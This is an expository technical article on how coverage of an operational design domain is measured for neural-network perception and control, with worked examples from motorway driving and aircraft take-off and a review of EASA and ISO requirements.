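# Measuring coverage of an operational design domain for neural-network perception and control

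## What an operational design domain is and what a coverage claim says

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a developer intends an automated system, or one component of it, to work. The term comes from the car industry. The usual definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) repeats, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since extended the term to any AI-based system and its machine-learning component. Coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions that a body of data reaches. Developers cite it as evidence that they have tested a system across its whole ODD, but how strong that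 evidence is depends on several choices that the percentage does not show.

The ODD of a driving function might consist of motorways with marked lanes, speeds up to 110 km/h, any time of day, and any weather except snow. The standard ISO 34503 (2023) sorts such conditions into scenery (road types, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, illumination) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). Regulators want manufacturers to describe the ODD in writing. A draft global regulation on automated driving included this request, according to the law firm Sidley. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules in June 2026.

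*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives a more compact example from aviation, a machine-learning component that works only during take-off. Its ODD has two parameters (named, measurable conditions). Altitude runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet, and airspeed runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound). The example assumes there is too little take-off data from below sea level, so the trained model inside the component has a narrower ODD, in which altitude starts at 0 feet.

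The operational domain, unlike the ODD, is the set of conditions the system actually meets, whether or not anyone specified them. In the take-off example, the specification stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed on take-off, so the real upper limit is Mach 0.5 when they are in service. A test campaign could cover every part of the specified region and include no tests between Mach 0.4 and 0.5. ISO acknowledges in its standard that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that occurs in the real environment, and it calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

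The vocabulary differs between industries, which can mislead readers. ISO and the British standards body BSI (2023) call the real-world conditions the "target operational domain". In EASA's 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the operational domain is a specification of the operating conditions for the whole AI-based system, which the ODD refines for the machine-learning component. EASA still writes of a system's "declared operational domain" in a 2026 paper on its approach to AI. In a European aviation document, full coverage of the operational domain therefore means coverage of the declared conditions, which may not include every condition aircraft meet in service.

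### Light rain at dusk in three spaces

Suppose the motorway function uses a camera and a neural network to detect other vehicles, and the car is driving in light rain at dusk. The specification describes this condition as a combination of two ranges, one for rain rate and one for illumination. The developer might divide rain rate into four bins (dry, light up to 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate and heavy) and illumination into three (day, dusk and night). Each combination of a rain bin and an illumination bin is a cell, so there are twelve cells, and light rain at dusk is one of them. A rain gauge and a light meter are enough to decide whether a given moment belongs to that cell.

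The network receives an image, not the rain and light readings. Each image is one point in the input space, the set of all values the raw sensor input can take. This single cell contains far more different images than anyone could collect. Images within the same ranges of rain and light can show tail lights reflected in wet asphalt, a car ahead smeared by a drop on the lens, or spray from a lorry. The cell also has no sharp edges in the input space, because a photograph taken at 2.4 millimetres of rain an hour can look just like one taken at 2.6, although the grid puts them in different cells.

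Each layer of the network represents the image as a list of numbers. The space of these lists is the layer's feature space, and each image from the cell is a point in it. These points need not lie close together. Training shapes the features for detecting vehicles, so images with bright tail lights may lie close together whatever the weather, and some images of light rain at dusk may lie nearer to dry night scenes than to one another. Fifty images from the cell can all fall in a small part of the region that the cell's images could occupy.

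*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, notes that ODD boundaries for the whole system do not always line up with the data boundaries that matter for the network. This is largely not a problem for the take-off component, because altitude and Mach number are themselves inputs to the model, so a cell of the ODD is a small box in the input space. With cameras and laser scanners, the ODD and the input space differ, and the terms need care. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses "input space" and "feature space" as synonyms, and EASA defines the input space through feature vectors. That does little harm where a model takes a few numbers as input, but it obscures the difference between an image and the network's representation of it.

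### What the percentage is a fraction of

A coverage figure over cells has a simple form. Let S be the set of cells that the developer wants to reach, n(c) the number of images in cell c, and m the minimum number of images for a cell to count. Then

coverage = (number of cells in S with n(c) ≥ m) ÷ (number of cells in S).

Suppose the developer of the motorway function has 1,000 test images, distributed over the twelve cells as follows.

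| Rain | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 520 | 120 | 200 |
| Light | 80 | 6 | 40 |
| Moderate | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| Heavy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With m = 1, a cell needs only one image to count as covered. Eight of the twelve cells qualify, so coverage is 67 per cent. With m = 20, light rain at dusk (six images) and moderate rain at night (nine images) no longer qualify, and coverage falls to 50 per cent. If the developer removes heavy rain from the ODD, three empty cells leave the denominator, and coverage with m = 1 rises to eight out of nine, or 89 per cent. The developer can also weight each cell by its expected frequency in use. If the four empty cells together make up 3 per cent of expected driving, weighted coverage with m = 1 is 97 per cent.

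All four figures correctly describe the same thousand images. However, removing heavy rain is legitimate only if the vehicle does not drive itself in heavy rain. Otherwise, the calculation omits cells that the vehicle can still encounter while driving itself.

When a space has no ready-made cells, as in feature space, the developer has to define regions geometrically, and the rule for doing so can distort the result. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Hirschle's findings on two such rules. One encloses all samples in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them. A new sample inside the hull doesn't increase the measured coverage, even if there were no other samples near it. The other rule draws a ball around every sample. Depending on the radius, it can overestimate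 coverage and even give values above one.

The denominator needs as much scrutiny. A rectangular grid over the take-off example includes the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, which represents an aircraft at rest on a runway at that height. Kaakai and colleagues point out that no such runway exists. Coverage can never reach 100 per cent if the developer leaves impossible cells in the denominator, but the developer must justify each cell removed.

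Conditions the specification does not mention are harder to handle. ASAM OpenODD, an industry format for writing ODDs, has a restrictive mode that excludes them and a permissive mode that includes them (*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, 2025). The motorway ODD above does not mention fog, so in permissive mode fog belongs to the domain, but the grid has no cell for it.

Some coverage figures give a share of the recorded data rather than of the ODD. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. Their Type I measure is the share of the ODD that a set of recorded driving scenarios covers, while their Type II measure is the share of the recorded driving data that a catalogue of scenario categories covers. A Type II figure of 99 per cent means that the catalogue accounts for nearly everything in the recordings, even if they were all made on dry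 afternoons.

### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete when every required cell or combination occurs in it. It is representative when its proportions match those expected in operation. EASA defines both terms along these lines and leaves developers to specify, in their data quality requirements, how much of the ODD the data must cover to count as complete.

The table below reduces the motorway example to four cells and ten images to show that the two properties are distinct. The frequencies for expected operation are invented.

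| Cell | Expected share | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 3 images | 6 images |
| Dry, dusk | 20% | 3 images | 2 images |
| Light rain, day | 19% | 2 images | 2 images |
| Light rain, dusk | 1% | 2 images | 0 images |

Set A is complete because it includes images from all four cells. It is not representative, because light rain at dusk makes up 20 per cent of its images but 1 per cent of expected driving. Set B matches the expected proportions as closely as ten images can, but it is incomplete.

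This tension is typical of rare conditions. Ten images drawn at random from operation would miss a cell with a 1 per cent share about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Adding pictures of light rain at dusk to set B would make it complete but less representative. A complete set gives the developer a chance to find a failure that occurs only in the rare cell, but a representative set is better for estimating how often the system will fail in use, because a plain average over set A would give light rain at dusk twenty times its proper weight.

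### Coverage and correct behaviour

The network's responses to the inputs do not affect coverage. If the vehicle detector misses the car ahead in all six images of light rain at dusk, the cell still counts as covered and coverage stays at 67 per cent.

A formula from Pai makes the separation explicit. Pai considers a neural network that reads images from a forward-facing camera on a taxiing aircraft and detects "No Entry" signs, so that the aircraft can warn its crew. The probability that the network fails is

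P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the response to x is incorrect and 0 if it is correct. If we group the inputs by cell, the same sum becomes Σ p(c) · r(c), with p(c) the probability of cell c and r(c) the failure rate within it. Representativeness concerns p(c). Coverage establishes only that the data contain some images from which an engineer could begin to estimate r(c).

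Six correct responses would be only weak evidence that the detector is reliable in this cell. As Pai notes, a network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same response. But a pass on one image doesn't show how the network will respond to another in which spray hides half the car. A detector that fails on 30 per cent of the images in this cell would still pass six independently drawn ones about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

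### The contrast with code coverage

In safety-critical engineering, as Stefani and colleagues observe, "coverage" traditionally meant structural measures of program code. For example, a conventional program might double the following distance if the rain rate exceeds 2.5 millimetres an hour and otherwise leave it unchanged. One test at 1 millimetre an hour and another at 5 execute both branches of this rule, so branch coverage is 100 per cent. This does not prove the program correct, since the doubled distance may still be too short. But the denominator is the number of branches in the program text, which a tool can count, and an engineer who doubts a branch can read it.

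A neural network has no such list. Kaakai and colleagues write that learning algorithms infer its intended behaviour from data, whereas a conventional program's behaviour is specified and programmed. No line of the network's code deals with light rain at dusk. The code that runs a typical image network consists largely of multiplications and additions, done in the same order for every image. A single picture of a dry road at noon can exercise almost all of that code, so one test could bring code coverage close to 100 per cent without showing how the network behaves in rain.

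Developers therefore measure coverage over the ODD instead of the program, which means people have to list what must be covered themselves. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* remarks that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operational domain well, which makes this list hard to write.

A coverage figure does not show whether the ODD's list of parameters is missing one. In the take-off example, a point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet lies inside the ODD, yet the model returns the response appropriate to Mach 0.225 at that altitude. This happens because the specification ignores air temperature, and warmer air changes the Mach number. A developer could fill every cell of the altitude and speed grid with data from cold airfields and correctly report 100 per cent coverage. If temperature were added as a third parameter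 with four bins, the same data would cover only 25 per cent of the cells.

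## Why samples cannot fill the space of raw sensor inputs

A developer who doubts the list of parameters cannot replace it by testing the network on every possible image, because there are too many. An 8-bit colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels consists of 6,220,800 numbers (three per pixel), each with 256 possible values. That makes 256 to the power of 6,220,800 different images, or about 10 to the power of 15 million.

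The number of possible images overstates the number of tests needed. Almost all of these images are coloured static, which a camera on a motorway could not produce. One test is also enough for two images that differ by one brightness step in one pixel, provided the network responds to both in nearly the same way. A better argument would be based on the number of tests needed when each test also covers similar images.

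### How far one test reaches

Suppose a network in the motorway function estimates the gap to the car ahead, and the developer tolerates an error of up to 2 metres. On one test image x the error is 1 metre, so the test passes with a margin m of 1 metre. Suppose also that the error changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. The smallest such L is called the Lipschitz constant. For any other input y,

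error(y) ≤ error(x) + L · distance(x, y).

The error at y therefore stays within the tolerance as long as L · distance(x, y) is no larger than m. A passed test at x covers every input in a ball of radius r = m/L around x. If every input number runs from 0 to 1, m is 1 metre and L is 20 metres per unit, the radius is 0.05.

L has to bound how fast the error changes. The error can change with the network's estimate or with the true gap, so a safe L is the sum of the constants for both. L can be global or local. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) defines the global constant over all possible inputs and the local constant over a chosen set around a given input. The local constant is often far smaller, which gives a larger ball, but it holds only within the chosen set.

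Without further knowledge of the network, the developer can conclude nothing about inputs outside the balls. Suppose every test passed with margin m, and some input y lies further than r from all of them. The error could be 1 metre on every test image and rise at rate L in every direction from there. This would be consistent with every test result and with the limit on L, yet the error at y would exceed 2 metres. To rule this out, the developer needs enough tests for every input to lie inside some ball.

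### How many balls it takes

The covering number of a space is the fewest balls of a given radius needed to contain every point of it. It is easy to calculate for a cube of side 1 in d dimensions if the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate. A ball of radius r is then itself a small cube of side 2r, with volume (2r)ᵈ. The large cube has volume 1, so covering it takes at least 1/(2r)ᵈ balls. When 1/(2r) is a whole number, a regular grid achieves exactly that:

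covering number = (1/(2r))ᵈ.

With Euclidean distance, the balls are round and must overlap to leave no gaps. The number of balls needed is at least the cube's volume divided by the volume of one ball, and this lower bound also grows as (1/r)ᵈ.

| Dimensions | r = 0.05, largest difference | r = 0.025, largest difference | r = 0.05, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | at least 1,900 |
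| 6 | 1 million | 64 million | at least 12 million |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ | at least 4 × 10²⁷ |

A simulator can run a thousand tests easily and a million given more time. With r = 0.05, a million tests would cover at most one part in 10¹⁴ of the 20-dimensional cube. Covering all of it would take at least 10²⁰ tests, or about three million years at a million tests a second. A computer ten times faster could cover only one more dimension in the same time.

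The middle column also applies to a developer who cannot place tests exactly on a grid, as is usual with a camera. If an image may fall anywhere in its grid box, the boxes must have side 0.05 to guarantee that everything in the box lies within 0.05 of the image. This doubles the number of boxes along each dimension, which multiplies the total by eight in three dimensions and by about a million in 20.

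### The reply that real images have few dimensions

The cube of all pixel values has 6.2 million dimensions, but camera images don't spread through it evenly. If the car ahead moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixels change together, but one number describes the movement. The manifold hypothesis is the general claim that real images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space around it. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along it. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the covering number of such a surface grows with its intrinsic dimension rather than with the dimension of the surrounding space.

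How many directions are there? Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number for several well-known image collections. Their method rests on how quickly neighbours accumulate. If data spread evenly over a surface of dimension d, doubling the search distance around an image multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵈ, which is 4 on an ordinary surface and 1,024 in ten dimensions. For each image x, the method measures the distances T₁ to Tₖ to its k nearest neighbours and calculates

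estimate at x = 1 ÷ [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over j from 1 to k−1. To get one figure for the whole collection, Pope and colleagues average the reciprocals of these estimates and invert the result. The ranges below come from values of k between 3 and 20.

| Collection | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
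| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 |

Experiments also support this reply. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic images with a controlled number of free directions. The classifiers needed more training images to reach a given error when there were more free directions, but enlarging the images made almost no difference. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image-generating networks. Models trained on data with 10 free directions produced better images than models trained on data with 100, and the gap widened slightly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

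The intrinsic dimension is the right exponent, but it is still too large for samples to fill the space. Twenty directions with ten steps in each need 10²⁰ samples, and ImageNet's estimated intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43 would require between 10²⁶ and 10⁴³. Even two steps in each of 26 directions would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, samples, while ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. Networks trained on ImageNet still classify new photographs well because good average accuracy, unlike a guarantee for every image, does not require an example near every possible image.

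The estimates may also be too low. Pope and colleagues checked their method on images from a generator with a known number of free inputs. For one class of images, the estimates were near 10 with 10 free inputs, but only between 20 and 32 with 128. The generator may not make full use of all 128 inputs, so the actual error may be smaller than this gap, but the result gives little reason to trust a low estimate. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on photographs of a sculpted face, for which the accepted dimension is three (two for the camera position and one for the lighting). The methods' estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. On images of the handwritten digit 1, they ranged from 7.9 to 84.7.

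Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimension estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and adds that later work found earlier nearest-neighbour figures to be severe underestimates. However, Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, point out that the original proof behind FLIPD, a leading estimator, covered only flat surfaces, an assumption they call highly unrealistic. None of these collections consists of driving footage, so a developer of the motorway function could not borrow a number from them. The dispute over estimates hardly matters for coverage, since 20 directions are already too many to cover with samples and most of the estimates for photographs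 are higher.

### How small the safe radius can be

The calculations so far assumed a radius of 0.05. In practice the developer has to find the Lipschitz constant L. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does so efficiently for large networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives the simplest guaranteed upper bound, and the steepest slope at any of the sample images gives a lower bound. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, Khromov and Singh report that no theoretical upper bound of this kind exists.

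They argue that the true value of L is usually close to the lower bound. In a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound 389, while a dense sample of a million points gave 144. However, a safe radius requires an upper bound, because underestimating L makes the balls too large. Sampling this densely was possible only because the problem had two dimensions.

A loose bound multiplies the number of tests needed, and the multiplier grows with the dimension. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, for an encoder network on MNIST images, the steepest slope observed between pairs of images was 18.9, while the guaranteed bounds were 801 and 2,042. Using 801 instead of 18.9 makes the radius m/L 42 times smaller, which in 20 dimensions multiplies the number of tests by about 3 × 10³². If m/L is less than 1/255 (about 0.004), the ball contains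 only the image that the developer tested, because two different 8-bit images differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel.

Better bounds would not make the radius large everywhere, because networks sometimes change their output over tiny distances. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's error, and found hardly perceptible changes that made it misclassify the image. The same changes could mislead a second network trained on different data. Larger and newer models are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tested two open models that answer questions about pictures, and both lost accuracy under changes of at most 16/255 of the brightness range to any pixel value. Across all the strengths tested, LLaVA's accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage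 points, while Llama 3.2 Vision's loss levelled off at about 10.

Small camera movements are harder to dismiss as irrelevant to operating conditions than perturbations that an opponent has to search for. In 2018, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* reported that moving an image down by one pixel could change a network's output with a probability of up to 30 per cent. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a slight turn of the camera and found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40 per cent of test images in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Their remedy reduced the share of images on which a one-pixel shift could fool such models to below 5 per cent, but lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent.

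These shifts also show that the distance can be a poor measure of visual similarity. When a sharp edge moves by one pixel, some pixels change from dark to bright, so the distance between the two images can be close to its maximum even though a person would call them identical. Even a ball with a large radius can therefore exclude an image of the same scene taken a moment later.

### The counter-argument from well-separated classes

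Small safe radii may be caused by present networks rather than by the task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, using a property they call r-separation. Classes are r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the smallest distance between examples from different classes in four image collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. It was 0.212 in the CIFAR-10 training set, where researchers typically test robustness with perturbations of 0.031. In a restricted version of ImageNet, it was 0.180, compared with typical test perturbations of 0.005. They had to exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images to get such figures.

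They then proved that separation makes a perfect and robust classifier possible. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest point of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. At a true example, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score. On this view, a network that fails under tiny perturbations has learned a jagged boundary where a smoother one could be just as accurate.

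The proof establishes only that such a classifier exists, and a coverage claim needs more than that. The ideal classifier has to know every point of every class in advance, which a finite sample cannot provide. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances measured in the collected data are not conclusive for the whole distribution. Trained models have not reached this ideal either. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the ten most robust models on each of its benchmarks with ordinary ones, and found that their standard accuracy was still 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points below that of the median ordinary model. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty to the large amount of data that robust classifiers seem to need in order to work on new images.

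Even if a network achieved the full separation, filling the space would take too many balls. The radius would be half of 0.212, or 0.106, so it would take five balls along each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, or about 10²¹⁴⁷ for the whole cube. Current robustness targets for full-size photographs are smaller. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected its ImageNet models from a public ranking of robustness to changes of 4/255. If every possible image from the motorway camera had a safe radius that large, the number of balls needed to fill the space would fall from 10 to the power of 15 million to about 10 to the power of 9 million.

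Separation between classes is also less plausible for a vehicle detector than for a collection of tidy photographs. As road spray thickens, an image with a car ahead gradually becomes one where no car is visible. This leaves no gap between the two classes in a part of the ODD where the developer most needs to know how the network behaves.

### Distances and hulls in many dimensions

Being close to a test image, or between several, means much less in hundreds of dimensions than in two or three, so neither idea helps much with a new image that lies outside every ball.

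For two points chosen at random in a d-dimensional cube of side 1, the average squared straight-line distance is d/6. The typical distance therefore grows with the square root of the dimension, while its standard deviation stays at about 0.24 or 0.25. In three dimensions the typical distance is 0.66, so some pairs are several times closer than others. In 3,072 dimensions it is 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 1 per cent of that, and the nearest test image is hardly nearer than any other. This effect, known as the concentration of distances, is weaker for real images, which cluster along far fewer directions, but it does not vanish. If a million tests are spread at random over a 20-dimensional cube, on average fewer than one lies within 0.25 of a new point by the largest-difference measure, even though 0.25 is five times the radius in the earlier example.

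The volume of a cube also concentrates near its surface as the number of dimensions grows. The part of a unit cube within 0.05 of its surface makes up 27 per cent of the volume in three dimensions, 47 per cent in six and 88 per cent in 20. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes from this concentration that a model must extrapolate when data have many intrinsic dimensions, even if new data come from the same source as the training data.

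Here, a new point counts as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the existing data. It is outside if it lies further out than every sample in at least one direction. Suppose there are 1,000 samples with independent coordinates. In any one coordinate, a new point has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being the largest or the smallest. Over 1,000 coordinates, the chance that this happens at least once is about 86 per cent. The chance of extrapolation is higher still, because the point can also lie furthest out in a direction that is not parallel to any coordinate axis.

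*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) relies on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread evenly through a ball. If the number of points stays slightly below 2^(d/2), then as the dimension d grows, it becomes almost certain that every point lies outside the convex hull of the others. The 2021 paper treats this threshold as the number of points needed for the hull to contain a single new point, which is too optimistic. Above the threshold, at least one of the points lies inside the hull of the others, but the hull still fills little of the ball. *Random volumes in d-dimensional polytopes* (2020) reports that filling most of a ball takes roughly d^(d/2) points. In 20 dimensions, the threshold is about a thousand points, while filling most of the ball takes about 10¹³. For a cube, the number of points needed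 grows only exponentially, and *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) proves that it grows at least exponentially for a broad family of distributions.

Even when data have a low intrinsic dimension, new samples can fall outside the hull of the training samples. Points on a circle, for example, vary in only one direction, yet none of them lies inside the hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues showed with synthetic data that the chance of a new sample falling inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curved surface on which the data lie. They also tested the 512 features that a trained ResNet18 network computes from each ImageNet picture. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90 per cent of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26 per cent with 20 features and to 1 per cent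 with 30.

They conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model generalises, because good models work almost entirely on inputs outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) adds that distance from the hull still matters. CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the training hull, but only by about 27 per cent of its diameter, which limits how far a learned boundary can err before it reaches them.

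In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the premise. He used a second network to compress the last hidden layer of several small networks, and found that four to eight dimensions preserved nearly all of their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. However, the compression itself may have contributed to this result. Balestriero and colleagues showed that common compression methods make many corners of a high-dimensional cube appear to lie inside the hull of the other corners, although none of them does.

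The two sides disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a network will fail on an image outside the hull or succeed on one inside it. This limits any coverage figure based on hulls, whichever space the developer uses.

### When sampling would be enough

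Sampling can verify the output for every input when there are few dimensions and L is known. The take-off component described earlier comes close to meeting these conditions, since its model takes only altitude and Mach number as inputs. If both are scaled to run from 0 to 1, covering the input space with a radius of 0.05 requires only 100 tests. But the developer still needs a proven L, and the assumed margin must hold at every test. The two inputs must also determine the right answer, which they don't, because it also depends on air temperature.

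For larger networks, the developer can fix L in advance. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* works mainly with 1-Lipschitz classifiers, whose scores cannot change by more than the input does. This makes it easy to calculate a guaranteed radius around each tested image. However, fixing L does not change the exponent, so complete sampling is feasible only if the inputs also have few dimensions.

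A simulator can reduce the number of dimensions to cover. Suppose six numbers, such as rain rate, sun height and the gap to the car ahead, determine every image it produces, and changing them by one unit changes the image by at most C. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the general rule that if balls of radius r/C cover the six-dimensional space of settings, the same number of balls of radius r cover the resulting images. A million tests might then be enough. The guarantee extends only to images the simulator can produce, with its particular lorries and kind of spray. C can also be very large, because sharp edges move abruptly from one pixel to the next as objects move.

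The developer can also stop requiring certainty about every input. *ModelGuard* (2021), a method for checking Lipschitz models while they run, draws random points from a model's parameter space. Because calculating the exact share of the space that the points cover takes too much computation as the problem grows, it calculates a lower bound instead, with a stated risk that the bound is too high. Formal verification tries to prove a property for a whole region at once, without sampling.

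An even weaker claim concerns only how often the network fails in use. The number of tests needed to support it depends on the failure rate and the confidence required, not on the dimension of the input space, so a few thousand images can support a useful statement about a space of millions of dimensions. The tests must be representative of the inputs met in use and drawn independently.

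## Turning the domain into parameters that can be counted

Developers cannot collect every possible image, but they can list the conditions in the ODD, divide each into ranges and count how many combinations appear in the data. They have to read the assessor's requirements, list the parameters, choose ranges and bins, remove impossible combinations and label every image. A mistake in any of these steps can raise the coverage figure without any change in the data.

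### What assessors require

The relevant text in European aviation is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue was published in March 2024. EASA does not yet consider this guidance definitive. The paper sets numbered objectives and lists "anticipated means of compliance", the ways EASA expects developers to meet them. The table combines the two for the objectives most directly related to coverage.

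| Objective | What the developer has to do | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system | No figure |
| DA-04 | State requirements for the data, including completeness and representativeness | The developer sets the level |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against those requirements | The level set under DA-04 |
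| DM-08 | Confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD | The "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness |
| LM-16 | Confirm that the evaluation of the trained model covers all pairs of ODD parameters | All pairs, but no number of bins or images |

EASA therefore requires completeness without setting a numerical threshold. It names statistical tests for representativeness, but for completeness its main suggestion under DM-07 is to divide the space into hypercubes and count the data points in each. These hypercubes are the cells of the earlier examples, boxes with one dimension per parameter. The developer chooses the number of divisions according to the granularity each parameter needs. EASA adds that the assessment must be made case by case and usually takes extensive expert judgement.

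EASA also mentions principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the few directions in which they vary most, so that an engineer can look for clusters and empty patches in a plot. This check is weaker because an empty patch does not show which condition is missing, and the plot can look full even if the data have gaps in directions that the projection leaves out.

LM-16 comes closest to setting a threshold. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and the evaluation has to cover every pair. But a developer who divides each parameter into two bins will meet this requirement with far fewer images than one who uses ten. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) makes the related criticism that EASA specifies properties of the ODD but gives developers no guidance on its format or a method.

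Binding rules are still in preparation. In Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or team up with them, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA has also put a third issue of the concept paper out for consultation, which extends the guidance to advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. A developer who starts collecting data now would do well to agree on the level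 of completeness with the assessor first.

The standards for road vehicles also leave the figure to the developer. Under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when no component has failed, developers set and justify their own validation targets. Under ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, they derive data set requirements from the safety requirements on the AI component. ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy of conditions that helps developers list parameters, but it doesn't specify how many combinations the data must cover.

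### Listing the parameters

One example is a network that detects pedestrians in images from a car's forward camera, in town and at speeds up to 50 km/h. Its list of parameters starts from the ODD of the whole car. Kaakai and colleagues describe an ODD as an allocation in which engineers pass the system's operating conditions down through the layers of the design, giving each layer the portion it has to work in. The detector inherits light and rain from the car's ODD. It may also need parameters that matter only to the camera, such as EASA's examples of brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

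Hazard analysis is a more systematic source of parameters. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies it to an automated parking system. The method begins with a graph that links each of the system's abilities, such as detecting objects, to the outside conditions it depends on, which gives broad classes such as weather. The engineers then examine the events that lead to each hazard and the conditions that trigger those events, such as poor visibility or high speed, to derive measurable attributes such as rain intensity or fog density. For the pedestrian detector, the main hazard is that the car does not brake for a person. Working backwards from that hazard might produce six parameters: illumination, rain rate, sun in the camera's view, distance to the pedestrian, the share of the body hidden behind other objects, and the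 pedestrian's movement.

This list suits the camera but may not suit another sensor. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls the usual definition of an ODD a relatively high-level semantic description, and treats the data from each sensor as a separate distribution that depends on the ODD. Darkness affects a camera much more than a laser scanner, which supplies its own light.

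After the parameters are chosen, a taxonomy such as that of ISO 34503 is useful for checking what they leave out. Three of the six parameters are environmental conditions and three describe the pedestrian, a dynamic element, so none covers scenery, the standard's third group. The grid therefore does not distinguish an empty residential road from a shopping street with mannequins in the windows, although the shopping street is far more likely to cause false alarms. Adding street type would close part of this gap, but EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

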